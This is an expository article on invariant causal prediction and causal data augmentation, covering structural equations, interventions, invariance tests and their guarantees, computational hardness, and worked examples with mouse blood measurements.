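# Invariant causal prediction and causal data augmentation for prediction in new environments

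## Environments, interventions and what the learner is given

Invariant causal prediction and causal data augmentation are statistical methods for predicting a quantity under conditions that differ from those in which the training data were collected. Both use causal models, which are explicit hypotheses about which variables influence which others. The quantity to be predicted is the *outcome*, Y, and the other measured variables are the *predictors*. An *environment*, also called a "domain" or "context" in many papers, is any setting in which people collect data, such as a hospital, a country or a laboratory experiment with one gene switched off. The training data come from *source* environments, and the predictions are for a new *target* environment.

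An ordinary regression uses whatever pattern predicts best in the source environments, and that pattern may not hold in a new one. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, showed this with a computer-controlled tunnel they built, which contains a coloured lamp, polarising filters and light sensors. They fitted linear regressions for the reading of one sensor, with a growing number of predictors. The reading depends on the lamp's red, green and blue settings, and the error of the regression on those three settings alone varied least across environments. Regressions that added non-causal variables did better on data resembling the training set, but worse wherever an intervention affected the added variables, directly or through something upstream. Gamella and colleagues knew the physics of their tunnel, whereas an analyst studying a clinic or an economy usually also has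 to find out which variables are causes.

One remedy is to find an *invariant set*, a set of predictors given which the outcome has the same conditional distribution in all the environments being compared, and ignore the other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, built a statistical test around this idea to find the causes of an outcome, so *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) calls the method an identification procedure. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, applied the same principle to prediction. Ignoring the other variables can discard considerable information.

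The other remedy keeps every variable and models how the data arise. In *Few-Shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer*, Teshima, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) use the source environments to estimate a function that turns independent random noise into complete records, including the outcome. They then recombine the noise values that correspond to a few target records to produce many artificial ones, and train an ordinary predictor on the result. This method, *mechanism transfer*, is a form of *causal data augmentation*, which adds artificial training examples using a causal graph, structural equations or a known causal symmetry. The weakness of mechanism transfer is that any error in the estimated function passes into the artificial records.

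### Structural equations and causal graphs

A *structural equation* computes one variable from its direct causes and a *noise term*, which stands for every other influence on that variable. Suppose X, Y and Z are three blood measurements in mice, each written as a deviation from its average. Their structural equations are X = U, Y = bX + V and Z = cY + W, where the noise terms U, V and W are mutually independent. These equations and the distributions of the noise terms form a *structural causal model*. Its *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here X → Y → Z. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses the same system as the running example in a review of methods that learn such graphs from data.

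Substituting each equation into the next gives the *reduced form*, in which every variable depends on noise terms alone: X = U, Y = bU + V, and Z = bcU + cV + W. Anyone who knows b and c can also reverse the calculation and recover a single mouse's noise values from its three measurements, since U = X, V = Y − bX and W = Z − cY. Mechanism transfer depends on this reverse calculation. Teshima and colleagues point out that the reduced form always exists when the graph has no cycles and the noise terms are independent.

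Independence of the noise terms rules out a *hidden confounder*, an unmeasured variable that influences two or more of the measured ones. In *Structural Models and Econometrics*, a 1954 talk published after his death, Haavelmo (2015) gave the example of newspaper reports about a threat of war. The reports affect both the price that sellers set and how much buyers demand at any given price. A regression of demand on price then mixes the effect of the price with the effect of the news.

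Hidden confounders also matter for prediction, because they can destroy invariance even when the outcome's equation stays the same. Suppose X = H + U and Y = X + H + V, where H is unmeasured and has variance 1. The slope of a regression of Y on X is 1 + Var(H)/Var(X), which is 1.5 if U has variance 1. If the variance of U triples, the slope falls to 1.25, although the equation for Y has not changed. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) states more generally that the outcome's distribution given its observed causes can change whenever an intervention alters how the unobserved causes vary with the observed ones.

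### Kinds of intervention

An *intervention* is an outside change to one or more structural equations or noise distributions. A *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its former causes, most simply by fixing it at a constant. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a lawn sprinkler to show how this differs from observing the same value. The season affects both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs, and the rain and sprinkler together make the pavement slippery. Observing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes is evidence about the season, and so about the rain, but setting it to run for ten minutes is not. The joint distribution is p(season) p(sprinkler | season) p(rain | season) p(slipperiness | sprinkler, rain), and the intervention deletes the second factor and leaves the other three unchanged.

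A *soft* intervention changes a variable's mechanism but leaves some dependence on its causes. Peters and colleagues use soft interventions that scale a noise term or add something to it, with all coefficients unchanged. The additive kind is called a *shift* intervention. For example, a drug that raises Z by three units changes the last equation for the mice to Z = cY + W + 3. Z still carries information about Y, which it would not if the experimenter had fixed Z at 3.

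Many real interventions affect several variables at once. Peters and colleagues mention gene knockouts with off-target effects, which they treat as simultaneous changes to many noise distributions. Magliacane and colleagues also include such "fat-hand" interventions, and they do not require the analyst to know which variables an intervention affects. They record the intervention in a *context variable*, which describes the environment and which the system under study does not cause. Examples are whether a mouse received a drug, the dose, and the laboratory. The graph may have arrows from the context variable to any number of measurements.

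How much an intervention increases prediction error depends on which variable it changes and which predictors are used. Let b = c = 1, let U and V have variance 1, and let W have variance 0.25, so Z predicts Y better than X does. In the source environment, the best prediction of Y is X using X alone, 0.89Z using Z alone, and 0.2X + 0.8Z using both. The table gives the mean squared error of these three fixed formulas when a drug adds 3 to one variable in the target environment.

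| Predictors | Source | Drug adds 3 to X | Drug adds 3 to Z | Drug adds 3 to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Z alone | 0.22 | 0.33 | 7.33 | 0.33 |
| X and Z | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.96 | 0.56 |

X alone is the only choice whose error does not change when the drug acts on Z, but an analyst who looked only at source data would never choose it. In the last column, where the drug acts on the outcome directly, the cause becomes the worst predictor and the effect the best. Both Peters and colleagues and Magliacane and colleagues therefore exclude direct interventions on Y in their main results, and much of the practical debate over these methods is about whether that exclusion is believable.

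The idea that one equation can stay fixed while others change comes from econometrics. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, called it *autonomy* and credited the term to a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. He gave the example of testing a car on a flat, dry road to relate the pressure on the throttle to the top speed. The relation would be accurate enough to drive by, but a change in any working part could make it fail. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have far more autonomy because they describe parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others. For Haavelmo, autonomy was a matter of degree, relative to a class of conceivable changes. Whether a relation persists depends on which changes actually occur.

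He also observed that a relation obtained by combining others usually has less autonomy than each of them, and never more. This applies to the reduced form. In the mouse example, changing c leaves the equation for Y intact, but changing b alters two of the three lines of the reduced form. Mechanism transfer uses the whole reduced form, so every structural equation must hold in every environment, and only the noise distributions may differ. The drug that adds 3 to Z meets this requirement because it only changes the distribution of W, but fixing Z at 3 does not. Teshima and colleagues therefore call their assumption plausible when all environments share one causal mechanism and are in the same state of intervention.

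### Reading independence off a graph

A causal graph also implies which variables are statistically independent, and the rule for working this out is *d-separation*. A path is any sequence of neighbouring variables, whatever the direction of the arrows between them. Two variables are independent given a set of others if that set blocks every path between them. Blocking depends on the arrows at each intermediate variable:

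- In a chain, X → Y → Z, the ends are dependent, and holding Y fixed blocks the path. Once Y is known, X adds nothing to a prediction of Z.
- In a fork, X ← Y → Z, the ends share a cause, and holding that cause fixed blocks the path as well.
- In a collider, X → Z ← Y, two arrows meet. The path is blocked from the start, and conditioning on Z, or on anything that Z affects, opens it.

Colliders mislead people because conditioning on one can make its independent causes dependent. Suppose C records whether a mouse received a drug that raises Z, and the outcome Y also raises Z, so that C → Z ← Y. Across all mice, C and Y are unrelated. Among mice with the same high Z, a high Y probably raised Z in the untreated ones, and the drug probably raised it in the treated ones, so C predicts Y.

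Magliacane and colleagues open their paper with an example in which such a drug also acts on X. Two paths then connect C to the outcome: C → X → Y and C → Z ← Y. Holding X fixed blocks the first, and the collider Z already blocks the second. Y therefore has the same distribution given X in treated and untreated mice, and {X} is a *separating set*. Adding Z to the predictors opens the second path, which is why the formula using both variables fails in the table when the drug reaches Z.

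Two assumptions connect the graph to the data. Under the *Markov* assumption, every independence implied by d-separation holds in the distribution. *Faithfulness* is the converse, that the distribution contains no other independences. It fails when effects cancel. In a counterexample from Peters and colleagues, one variable directly raises Y by one unit but also lowers a second variable by one unit, which lowers Y by one. The total effect is zero, so the first variable looks unrelated to Y even though it is a cause. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but Ni notes that finite-sample guarantees often require the relevant associations to be some distance from zero, which is a stronger assumption than faithfulness. Magliacane and colleagues rely on faithfulness, but the confidence statements of Peters and colleagues do not.

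Even under both assumptions, independence tests cannot always identify the causal graph. The chain X → Y → Z, its reversal X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are independent given Y, so these tests cannot distinguish them with any amount of data from a single environment. Data from several environments can add the missing information, because an intervention on X changes Y only if X is a cause of Y.

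### Covariate shift and changed conditional distributions

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the predictors differs between source and target, but the conditional distribution of the outcome given all the predictors stays the same. The drug that adds 3 to X is an example, and the regression on X and Z keeps its error of 0.20. The drug that adds 3 to Z changes the conditional distribution, so a target mouse has a lower Y, on average, than a source mouse with the same X and Z.

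The distinction depends on which predictors are used. When the drug acts on X, the distribution of Y given both X and Z stays the same, but the distribution of Y given Z alone changes, and the error of the regression on Z rises from 0.22 to 0.33. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) based their method on this in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They assume that covariate shift holds for some subset of the predictors, rather than for all of them. The analyst can then apply any standard technique to that subset.

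The usual technique reweights the source cases to resemble the target, which works only if the sources contain cases like the target's. This problem remains even with an invariant set. As Magliacane and colleagues note, the predictors in a separating set may still have a different distribution in the target, and a curve fitted over one range of X can be badly wrong over another. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a linear relation.

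### Three data regimes

Methods also differ in what they receive from the target. A case is *labelled* if its record includes the outcome. All the methods in the table use labelled cases from the sources.

| Regime | Source environments | Data from the target | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Several | None | Peters and colleagues; Rojas-Carulla and colleagues |
| Unlabelled adaptation | One or more | Predictors without outcomes | Magliacane and colleagues |
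| Few-shot adaptation | Several | A few labelled cases | Teshima and colleagues |

The names of these regimes vary between papers. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat the case with unlabelled target data as a variant of domain generalisation, and they offer a second method, without guarantees, for cases with labelled target data. *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) fits none of the three regimes, because its augmentation method takes one dataset and a causal graph and involves no second environment.

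In domain generalisation, the analyst can check that a set of predictors is invariant across the sources but must assume that the invariance extends to the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say that the training data cannot test this, and they doubt that anything useful can be proved without some such assumption. The natural standard here is the worst case over a range of possible targets, and by that standard invariant predictors do well in theory. However, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain regression on the pooled source data frequently beats them on realistic benchmarks. Its explanation is that the source environments typically do not suffice to identify the invariant set, and that a predictor restricted to that set may be weak in the particular target.

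Unlabelled target data show some of what has changed. If the treated mice have an unchanged X and a Z that is 3 higher on average, something has acted downstream of X. The data cannot show whether it acted on Z or on Y, because with c = 1 both interventions produce the same joint distribution of X and Z. The difference matters for prediction, since in the table of errors the regression on X alone has an error of 1 if the intervention was on Z and 10 if it was on Y. Magliacane and colleagues assume that the change of environment has no direct effect on the outcome, and remark that the task seems impossible without an assumption of that type. In the same setting, *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* (2026) infers the values of an unobserved outcome from a known graph and the outcome's measured effects, and *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck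 for Domain Adaptation* (2026) compresses the predictors into a summary meant to stay stable across environments.

A few labelled target cases would largely settle the question about the mice, since the average of Y is 0 if the drug acts on Z and 3 if it acts on Y. When such cases are available, a method has to beat a regression trained on them alone. In the linear setting that Kostin and colleagues analyse, the excess error of that regression is at most of the order of d/n for d predictors and n target cases. With twenty predictors, source data could therefore improve predictions considerably if there are thirty target cases, but hardly at all if there are thirty thousand. Mechanism transfer uses labelled target cases, which are not available to methods for domain generalisation. If it predicts better than one of those methods, part of the gap may be due to the target outcomes and not to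 the way it uses causal structure.

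## How invariant causal prediction finds the causes of an outcome

The direct causes of the outcome form an invariant set as long as no intervention acts on the outcome's own equation and no hidden confounder interferes. Invariant causal prediction therefore tests every set of predictors for invariance across the source environments and reports the variables common to all the sets that pass. Peters and colleagues require the analyst to know which environment each case came from, but not which variables the interventions affected.

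### The procedure

The hypothesis for each set S of predictors is that S is invariant. In the linear version, a single equation with the same intercept and coefficients must predict Y from S everywhere, and its error term must be independent of S and have the same distribution everywhere. For the empty set, the hypothesis is simply that the distribution of Y never changes. The procedure has three steps:

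1. Test the hypothesis for every subset of the predictors, including the empty set, at a significance level α such as 0.05.
2. Report the intersection of the accepted sets, meaning the variables that all of them contain.
3. For each accepted set, fit a regression to the pooled data and compute a confidence interval for each coefficient. A variable's final interval is the union of its intervals over all the accepted sets, and a set that omits the variable contributes the value zero.

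The method accepts every set that the test fails to reject, so with little data it accepts almost every set. These usually include the empty set, in which case the method reports no causes. The confidence intervals are also conservative, because the interval for a variable includes zero if any accepted set omits that variable.

Peters and colleagues give two tests for the linear case. One, which this section calls the *regression-comparison test*, uses a method Chow published in 1960. It fits a regression on S to all the environments but one, predicts the outcomes in the remaining environment, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. If the noise is Gaussian, the squared errors, suitably scaled, follow a known F distribution. The test repeats this with each environment held out in turn and rejects S if any p-value falls below α divided by the number of environments.

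The *pooled-residual test* is faster but approximate. It fits one regression to all the data and then compares the residuals in each environment with those in the others, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. It ignores the sampling error in the fitted coefficients.

### Why the reported variables are causes

Let S\* be the set of direct causes of Y. Suppose that S\* is invariant and that the test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. Whenever the test accepts S\*, it is one of the sets that go into the intersection, so the intersection cannot contain anything outside S\*. Therefore

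P(reported set ⊆ S\*) ≥ P(the test accepts S\*) ≥ 1 − α.

With twenty predictors, the method runs more than a million tests, but it needs no correction for multiple testing because its guarantee depends only on the test of S\*. Wrongly accepting another set can only remove variables from the intersection. The confidence intervals can miss the true coefficients only if the test rejects S\* or the intervals computed from S\* are wrong. Each has probability at most α, so the intervals cover all the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

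The proof relies on the invariance of S\*, which requires that there are no interventions on Y's equation or noise term in any environment, and that the noise term is independent of the causes. Everything else may change, including which predictors influence each other. If the analyst suspects interventions on Y in a few environments, Peters and colleagues suggest testing a weaker hypothesis, that S is invariant in all but V environments, where V is a small number chosen in advance. The guarantee still holds, but more sets pass, so the method finds fewer causes.

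An analyst with only one dataset can still use the method by splitting the data into artificial environments according to a variable that Y does not affect, such as one measured before Y. Splitting on Y itself, or on anything Y affects, would invalidate the guarantee.

### A worked example

This example returns to the mice with X → Y → Z, where b = c = 1 and the noise variances are 1, 1 and 0.25. One group of mice is untreated, and each treated group receives a drug that adds 3 to one of the variables. These shifts leave every slope and residual variance unchanged, so a set is invariant exactly when its regression has the same intercept in all the groups compared. The table shows which sets pass with unlimited data. The brackets give the change in the intercept from untreated to treated mice.

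| Set | Untreated, drug on X | Untreated, drug on Z | Untreated, drug on X, drug on Z | Untreated, drug on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Rejected (3.00) | Accepted (0) | Rejected | Rejected (3.00) |
| {X} | Accepted (0) | Accepted (0) | Accepted | Rejected (3.00) |
| {Z} | Rejected (0.33) | Rejected (−2.67) | Rejected | Rejected (0.33) |
| {X, Z} | Accepted (0) | Rejected (−2.40) | Rejected | Rejected (0.60) |
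| **Reported causes** | X | None | X | None |

When the drug acts on X, both {X} and {X, Z} pass. Their intersection is {X}, so a single experiment is enough to identify X as the cause.

The drug that acts on Z rules out every set containing Z but leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty set therefore passes, so the intersection is empty even though {X} also passes. This is the correct answer for those data because nothing that could influence Y has changed.

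The assumption fails in the last column. With unlimited data, the test rejects every set, so the method reports no causes and makes no error. With thirty mice in each group, however, the pooled-residual test would usually accept {Z}. The drug raises both Y and Z by 3, so a regression of Y on Z fitted to all the mice has a slope of 0.94 and accounts for most of the difference in Y between the groups. The groups' average residuals then differ by 0.17, with a standard error of 0.12. The test would still reject the empty set and {X} by a wide margin, so the method would report Z as a cause of Y, although Z is an effect of Y.

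The same weakness has a milder consequence when the drug acts on X. Y and Z then have the same joint distribution as when the drug acts on Y, so with thirty mice per group the test would usually accept {Z} as well as {X}. The intersection of the accepted sets would be empty, and the method would miss the cause. Rejecting {Z} four times out of five would take nearly two hundred mice per group.

### Which interventions identify all the causes

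Even with unlimited data, the reported set may include only some of the causes. Adding environments can enlarge it but never shrink it, provided that none of them intervenes on Y. For linear models with Gaussian noise and one environment without interventions, Peters and colleagues prove that any one of the following is enough to identify all the causes:

- For every predictor, some environment fixes that predictor alone at a value other than its usual mean.
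- For every predictor, some environment changes the variance of that predictor's noise term alone, or shifts it.
- A single environment disturbs the noise terms of all the predictors at once, by independent random amounts.

The first two conditions require an experiment on every predictor, even those unrelated to Y. They are sufficient but far from necessary, as the example of the drug on X shows. Another theorem shows that if all the other causes of Y directly affect one cause, a single intervention on that cause identifies the whole set, except when the coefficients take coincidental values. Intervening on an effect of Y shows only that it is not a cause, and intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others gives no information about which variables are causes.

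The requirement to move a variable away from its mean excludes some experiments in which the method would miss the causes. Suppose Y = A + B + V and B = −A + W, where A and W have the same distribution with mean zero. Then A cancels out, leaving Y = W + V. Fixing A at zero doesn't change this, and fixing B at zero gives Y = A + V, which has the same distribution. The empty set passes in all three environments, so the method finds neither cause. Fixing B at any other value would shift Y and rule out the empty set.

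*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example of a different failure. The outcome has two causes, X1 and X3, and an effect, X4. Another variable, X2, influences X3. The environments differ only through interventions on X1 and X2. The relation between X2 and X3 never changes, so X2 can replace X3 as a predictor, and both {X1, X2} and {X1, X3} pass the invariance test. Six sets pass in total, and X1 is the only variable they share, so the method correctly reports X1 but misses X3. However, {X1} is not invariant, so a regression on X1 alone could fail in a new environment. The intersection gives a cautious list of causes, but accurate prediction may require a different set of variables.

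*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) describes all the invariant sets under two conditions. *Parent activation* means that no set omitting a direct cause of Y (a "parent" in the graph) is invariant across the available environments. *Descendant activation* means that no set containing a direct or indirect effect of Y (a "descendant") is invariant across them. If both conditions hold and no environment includes an intervention on Y, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendants.

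The mouse table shows what happens when only one of the two conditions fails. With only the drug on X, {X, Z} is invariant although Z is an effect, so descendant activation fails. With only the drug on Z, the empty set is invariant although it omits X, so parent activation fails. With both drugs, both conditions hold and {X} is the only invariant set. If the laboratory had also recorded the cage temperature, and it was unrelated to Y, {X, temperature} would be invariant too. In general, the parents are the smallest invariant set, but not necessarily the only one.

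These conditions amount to little more than the theorem's conclusion, and Patel does not derive them from weaker assumptions about the graph. Separating them is still useful because they matter for different purposes. Parent activation alone makes the intersection of the invariant sets equal the set of parents, since every invariant set then contains all the parents and the parents are themselves an invariant set. Descendant activation matters for predicting with a larger invariant set, because an effect of the outcome that looked stable in the source environments may not be stable in the target.

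Parent activation can fail even when the experiments move every cause. In some of Patel's simulations, the equation for Y levels off at high values, so after a large shift in one cause, changes in the other causes no longer affect Y. In a separate experiment, Patel weakened parent activation and then removed it. The overlap between reported and true causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03. In these cases, the method mostly returned nearly empty sets rather than incorrect ones.

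### How well the tests work

The guarantee depends on the test rejecting the true causes no more often than its nominal level. If a test at a nominal 5% level actually rejects them half the time, a correct report is guaranteed only with probability 0.5 instead of 0.95. The test performed as intended when Peters and colleagues simulated linear Gaussian data. Across 100 scenarios, with 1,000 datasets each, invariant causal prediction kept the probability of reporting any false cause at or below the chosen 5%, while for every competing method this probability reached 40% or more in some scenarios. In exchange, invariant causal prediction had less power to detect true causes. It was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 scenarios, whereas LiNGAM, a method that uses non-Gaussian noise to learn a causal graph, was the best in 54.

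Calibration is much harder when the test must also allow for nonlinear relations. Patel compared several designs on simulated data with ten predictors, five environments and a sample size of 2,000. Each was nominally a 5% test, and Patel applied it to the true causes, so every rejection was an error. Two natural designs failed badly:

- One design predicts Y with a regression on the pooled data, groups cases with similar predictions, and compares the residuals of different environments within each group. It wrongly rejected the true causes at a rate of 0.493 when the relation was linear. Cases with the same predicted Y can have quite different values of the predictors, so the comparison still mixes a change in the predictors with a change in the outcome's mechanism.
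- The generalised covariance measure, an existing test of conditional independence, uses the predictors to estimate both Y and the environment, and checks whether the remaining errors are correlated. Its false-rejection rate was 1.000. Strong interventions make the environment almost completely predictable from the predictors, and the method breaks down when that happens.

The second failure creates a trade-off, because strong interventions also best distinguish causes from other variables. Patel adopted a design that uses a more flexible regression and compares only cases with similar predictor values. Its false-rejection rates for three types of relation were 0.067, 0.060 and 0.087, slightly above the nominal level. It rejected only 28% of sets that consisted of the true causes plus one effect of Y. Accepting such sets does not add false causes to the intersection, but anyone who used one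 for prediction would rely on an unstable variable.

In a larger simulation with 1,000 predictors, four true causes and a sample size of 1,000, Patel's version of the method reported an average of 0.38 false causes per run, despite the theoretical guarantee. Patel explains that the guarantee does not hold in any run where the test rejects the set of true causes, since the remaining accepted sets may then share a variable that is not a cause. At a sample size of 2,000, Patel's version reported no false causes, and Peters and colleagues' linear version also reported none and found half of the true ones. The lasso, an ordinary sparse regression, found all four true causes but added six false ones. These figures are rough because each setting had only eight runs.

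Tests can also fail because they compare the wrong quantities. Zhang and colleagues describe two environments in which Y = X1 + V, and X2 is X1 plus noise. In the first, X1 has variance 1 and the noise in X2 has variance 4. In the second, the two variances are swapped. The slope of Y on X2 is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so {X2} is not invariant. But with equal numbers of cases, the pooled regression has a slope of 0.5 and its residuals have variance 2.25 in both environments. The pooled-residual test therefore accepts both {X1} and {X2}, and their intersection is empty however much data there is. The regression-comparison test would detect the difference, because when a regression fitted in either environment is used to predict Y in the other, the error variance is 3.6 instead of the expected 1.8.

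Conversely, a test that compares only slopes can miss a change in the error variance. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Y has variance 1 and an effect of Y equals 0.5Y plus noise in one environment and 2Y plus noise in the other. If the noise has variance 1, the slope of Y on this effect is 0.4 in both environments, but the error variance is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. A sound linear test therefore has to compare both the coefficients and the errors.

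### The cost of searching every subset

With p predictors there are 2^p subsets, about a million for twenty predictors and a billion for thirty. The search can stop early if the method accepts the empty set or two sets with no variable in common, because the intersection of the accepted sets is then certain to be empty. When the method does find causes, it has to examine every subset.

Peters and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One is to assume that Y has at most a few direct causes. With twenty predictors and at most three causes, there are only 1,351 sets to test. The other is to select promising variables with an ordinary regression method before testing. If this preselection keeps all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, the final report is correct with probability at least 1 − 2α. For their yeast data on 6,170 genes, they used both shortcuts, preselecting ten genes for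 each outcome and testing sets of up to three.

Gu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the difficulty in general, unless P = NP. Even in the simplest version of the problem, with two environments, linear regressions and exactly known covariances, it is *NP-hard* to decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. A fast algorithm for this decision would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

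The proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a search for an invariant set. The puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three terms. Seven of the eight possible combinations of values for a clause's terms make it true, and Gu and colleagues create one predictor for each of the seven. They then choose the covariances so that predictors that contradict each other cannot belong to the same invariant set. One extra predictor forces each invariant set to include exactly one combination from every clause. The puzzle's solutions then correspond one-to-one with the invariant sets.

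The problem stays hard even when there is at most one non-trivial invariant set, when each predictor is correlated with only a few others, and when an approximate answer would do. More data would not help, since the proof already assumes that the covariances are known exactly. But the result concerns the worst case, and real systems may be easier. For example, Gu and colleagues show that it is enough to examine the predictors one at a time and discard those whose individual slopes change across environments, provided that the true causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment and the environments differ enough to expose the misleading variables.

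Zhang and colleagues avoid listing all the subsets in most cases. They replace the 2^p tests with one test per variable, an idea from earlier work by Martinet and colleagues. To decide whether X1 is a cause, they look for the set without X1 that is closest to invariant. They score each set by adding up the squared differences between environments in its regression coefficients and error variances, so an invariant set scores zero. If even the lowest-scoring set without X1 has a large score, every invariant set must contain X1.

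They write this search as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each predictor has a variable that equals 1 if the set includes it and 0 if not. Allowing fractions between 0 and 1 makes the problem easy to solve, and the solution gives a lower bound on the score. A standard solver uses these bounds to discard groups of subsets that cannot contain the best one, and it can prove that its final answer is optimal.

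To decide how large a score must be to count as evidence, Zhang and colleagues divide the data in two. They use one half to collect plausible invariant sets and the other to simulate how much the scores of those sets vary by chance. Their guarantee against false causes holds only as the sample grows with the number of predictors fixed, so it is weaker than the guarantee of the regression-comparison test with Gaussian noise. In simulations with ten predictors and 500 cases per environment, the procedure found more of the true causes than the original method and reported no false causes at least 95% of the time.

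They also applied it to the light tunnel of Gamella and colleagues, with eleven predictors and five known causes. It made fewer false discoveries than their own method for estimating the full set of causes, but recovered the set less well overall. The test is fairly hard because two of the causes, the angles of the polarising filters, have nonlinear effects that the linear method cannot represent.

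The hardness result still applies to the mixed-integer approach, and the exact solver's running time rises quickly with the number of predictors. For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues use a heuristic that adds or removes one variable at a time. In their comparison, it was much faster than the exact solver and gave almost identical estimates, but it does not by itself guarantee that the chosen set is the best one.

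### Nonlinear relations, quantiles and hidden variables

Neither the general hypothesis of invariance nor the proof depends on linearity, so only the test has to change for nonlinear models. The analyst can fit a flexible regression to the pooled data and compare the residuals across environments, or test directly whether Y is independent of the environment given S. Zhang and colleagues cite nonlinear versions by Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2018) and an extension by Kook and colleagues (2025) for outcomes that are categories, counts or censored survival times.

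Quantiles offer another way to test the same hypothesis. If S is invariant, a tenth of the cases in every environment should lie above the curve for the 90th percentile of Y given S. Checking several percentiles can reveal a change in the spread or shape of the distribution that a comparison of averages would miss.

Hidden confounders make the errors depend on the causes, so the hypothesis has to change. Peters and colleagues propose dropping the requirement that the errors be independent of the causes and testing only whether some set of coefficients gives Y − γX the same distribution in every environment. The guarantee then holds if the environments affect the predictors but do not affect the hidden variables or directly affect Y. But ordinary regression can no longer supply the coefficients, and searching a grid of possible values for each subset takes time that grows exponentially with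 the number of predictors.

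## Which invariant variables predict best in a new environment

Invariant causal prediction reports only the variables that all the invariant sets share, to avoid naming a false cause. This can make predictions much worse. If the source environments are identical, every set of predictors is invariant and the intersection is empty, so a forecaster who relied on it would predict the average outcome for every case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that their method would instead use all the predictors.

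The same conflict arises in a milder form for the mice with X → Y → Z. As before, the slopes are 1 and the noise variances are 1, 1 and 0.25. Suppose the sources are untreated mice and mice given a drug that adds 3 to X. Invariant causal prediction reports only X, although {X, Z} is also invariant and adding Z to the regression cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.20. Z remains a good predictor as long as nothing changes how Y produces Z.

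*Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) describes a general rule from earlier work on "stabilized regression". If interventions act only on predictors, one can exclude the direct effects of Y that have been intervened on, along with everything downstream of them. The remaining predictors form an invariant set that contains all the direct causes of Y and usually other useful variables.

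### Choosing the most accurate invariant set

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues do not assume that the analyst knows the graph or the interventions. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the predictors, fit a linear regression to the pooled source data.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same distribution in all the source environments, and discard the subsets that fail.
3. Among the subsets that pass, choose the one with the smallest error on held-out source data.

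In simulations with three causes and three other variables, this procedure predicted better than a regression on all the predictors. With more than five source environments, it did as well as a regression on the true causes.

A weak test is more dangerous here than in invariant causal prediction, because the method may choose a wrongly accepted set, and unstable variables often predict very well in the source environments. If the significance level is close to zero, the test accepts every set and the method becomes an ordinary regression on all the predictors.

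The procedure also relies on the untestable assumption that invariance across the sources extends to the target. In the mouse example, it would choose {X, Z}, which fails if the target drug acts on Z. This failure can't be detected from the source data because neither source involves an intervention on Z. Magliacane and colleagues constructed a counterexample to the assumption, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can exclude only variables whose relation to the outcome changes between the sources. For cautious users, they suggest reporting the predictions from all accepted sets instead of only those from the most accurate set.

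With a few labelled target cases, a model can use the unstable variables too. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat those variables as missing in the source data, pool all the cases, and fit a joint Gaussian distribution. The source data then provide the relation between Y and the invariant set, and the target cases show how the other variables relate to both. In simulations, this method usually predicted better than a regression on the target cases alone, and when it did worse, the difference was small.

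### Which targets the optimality theorem covers

Suppose the analyst knows a set S that is invariant in the target as well as in the sources. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that predicting with E[Y | S] is then optimal against an adversary who chooses the target after seeing the predictor. This choice of f minimises

sup E_P[(Y − f(all predictors))²], taken over all P in a class 𝒫.

The class 𝒫 contains every joint distribution of the predictors and the outcome in which Y has the same conditional distribution given S as in the sources. The variables in S may have any distribution, and the other predictors may have any relation to S and Y. The one technical condition is that all these distributions have densities with respect to the same product measure. The linear version of the theorem compares linear predictors, and the nonlinear version compares all continuous functions.

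In the proof, the adversary starts with any target in the class, keeps the joint distribution of S and Y, and makes all the other predictors independent of both. This new target is also in the class, and no rule that uses the other predictors can beat E[Y | S] there, because they are now pure noise. In the mouse example, this corresponds to an experimenter setting Z at random. If Z keeps its usual variance of 2.25, the formula 0.2X + 0.8Z has an error of 3.08, while X alone still has an error of 1.00.

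The class excludes every target in which an intervention on the outcome or a change involving a hidden confounder alters the distribution of Y given S. It also depends on S, since the target with the drug that acts on Z belongs to the class for {X} but not for {X, Z}. The theorem therefore justifies predicting from a set already known to be invariant in the target, but not choosing the most accurate of several sets that passed a test in the sources.

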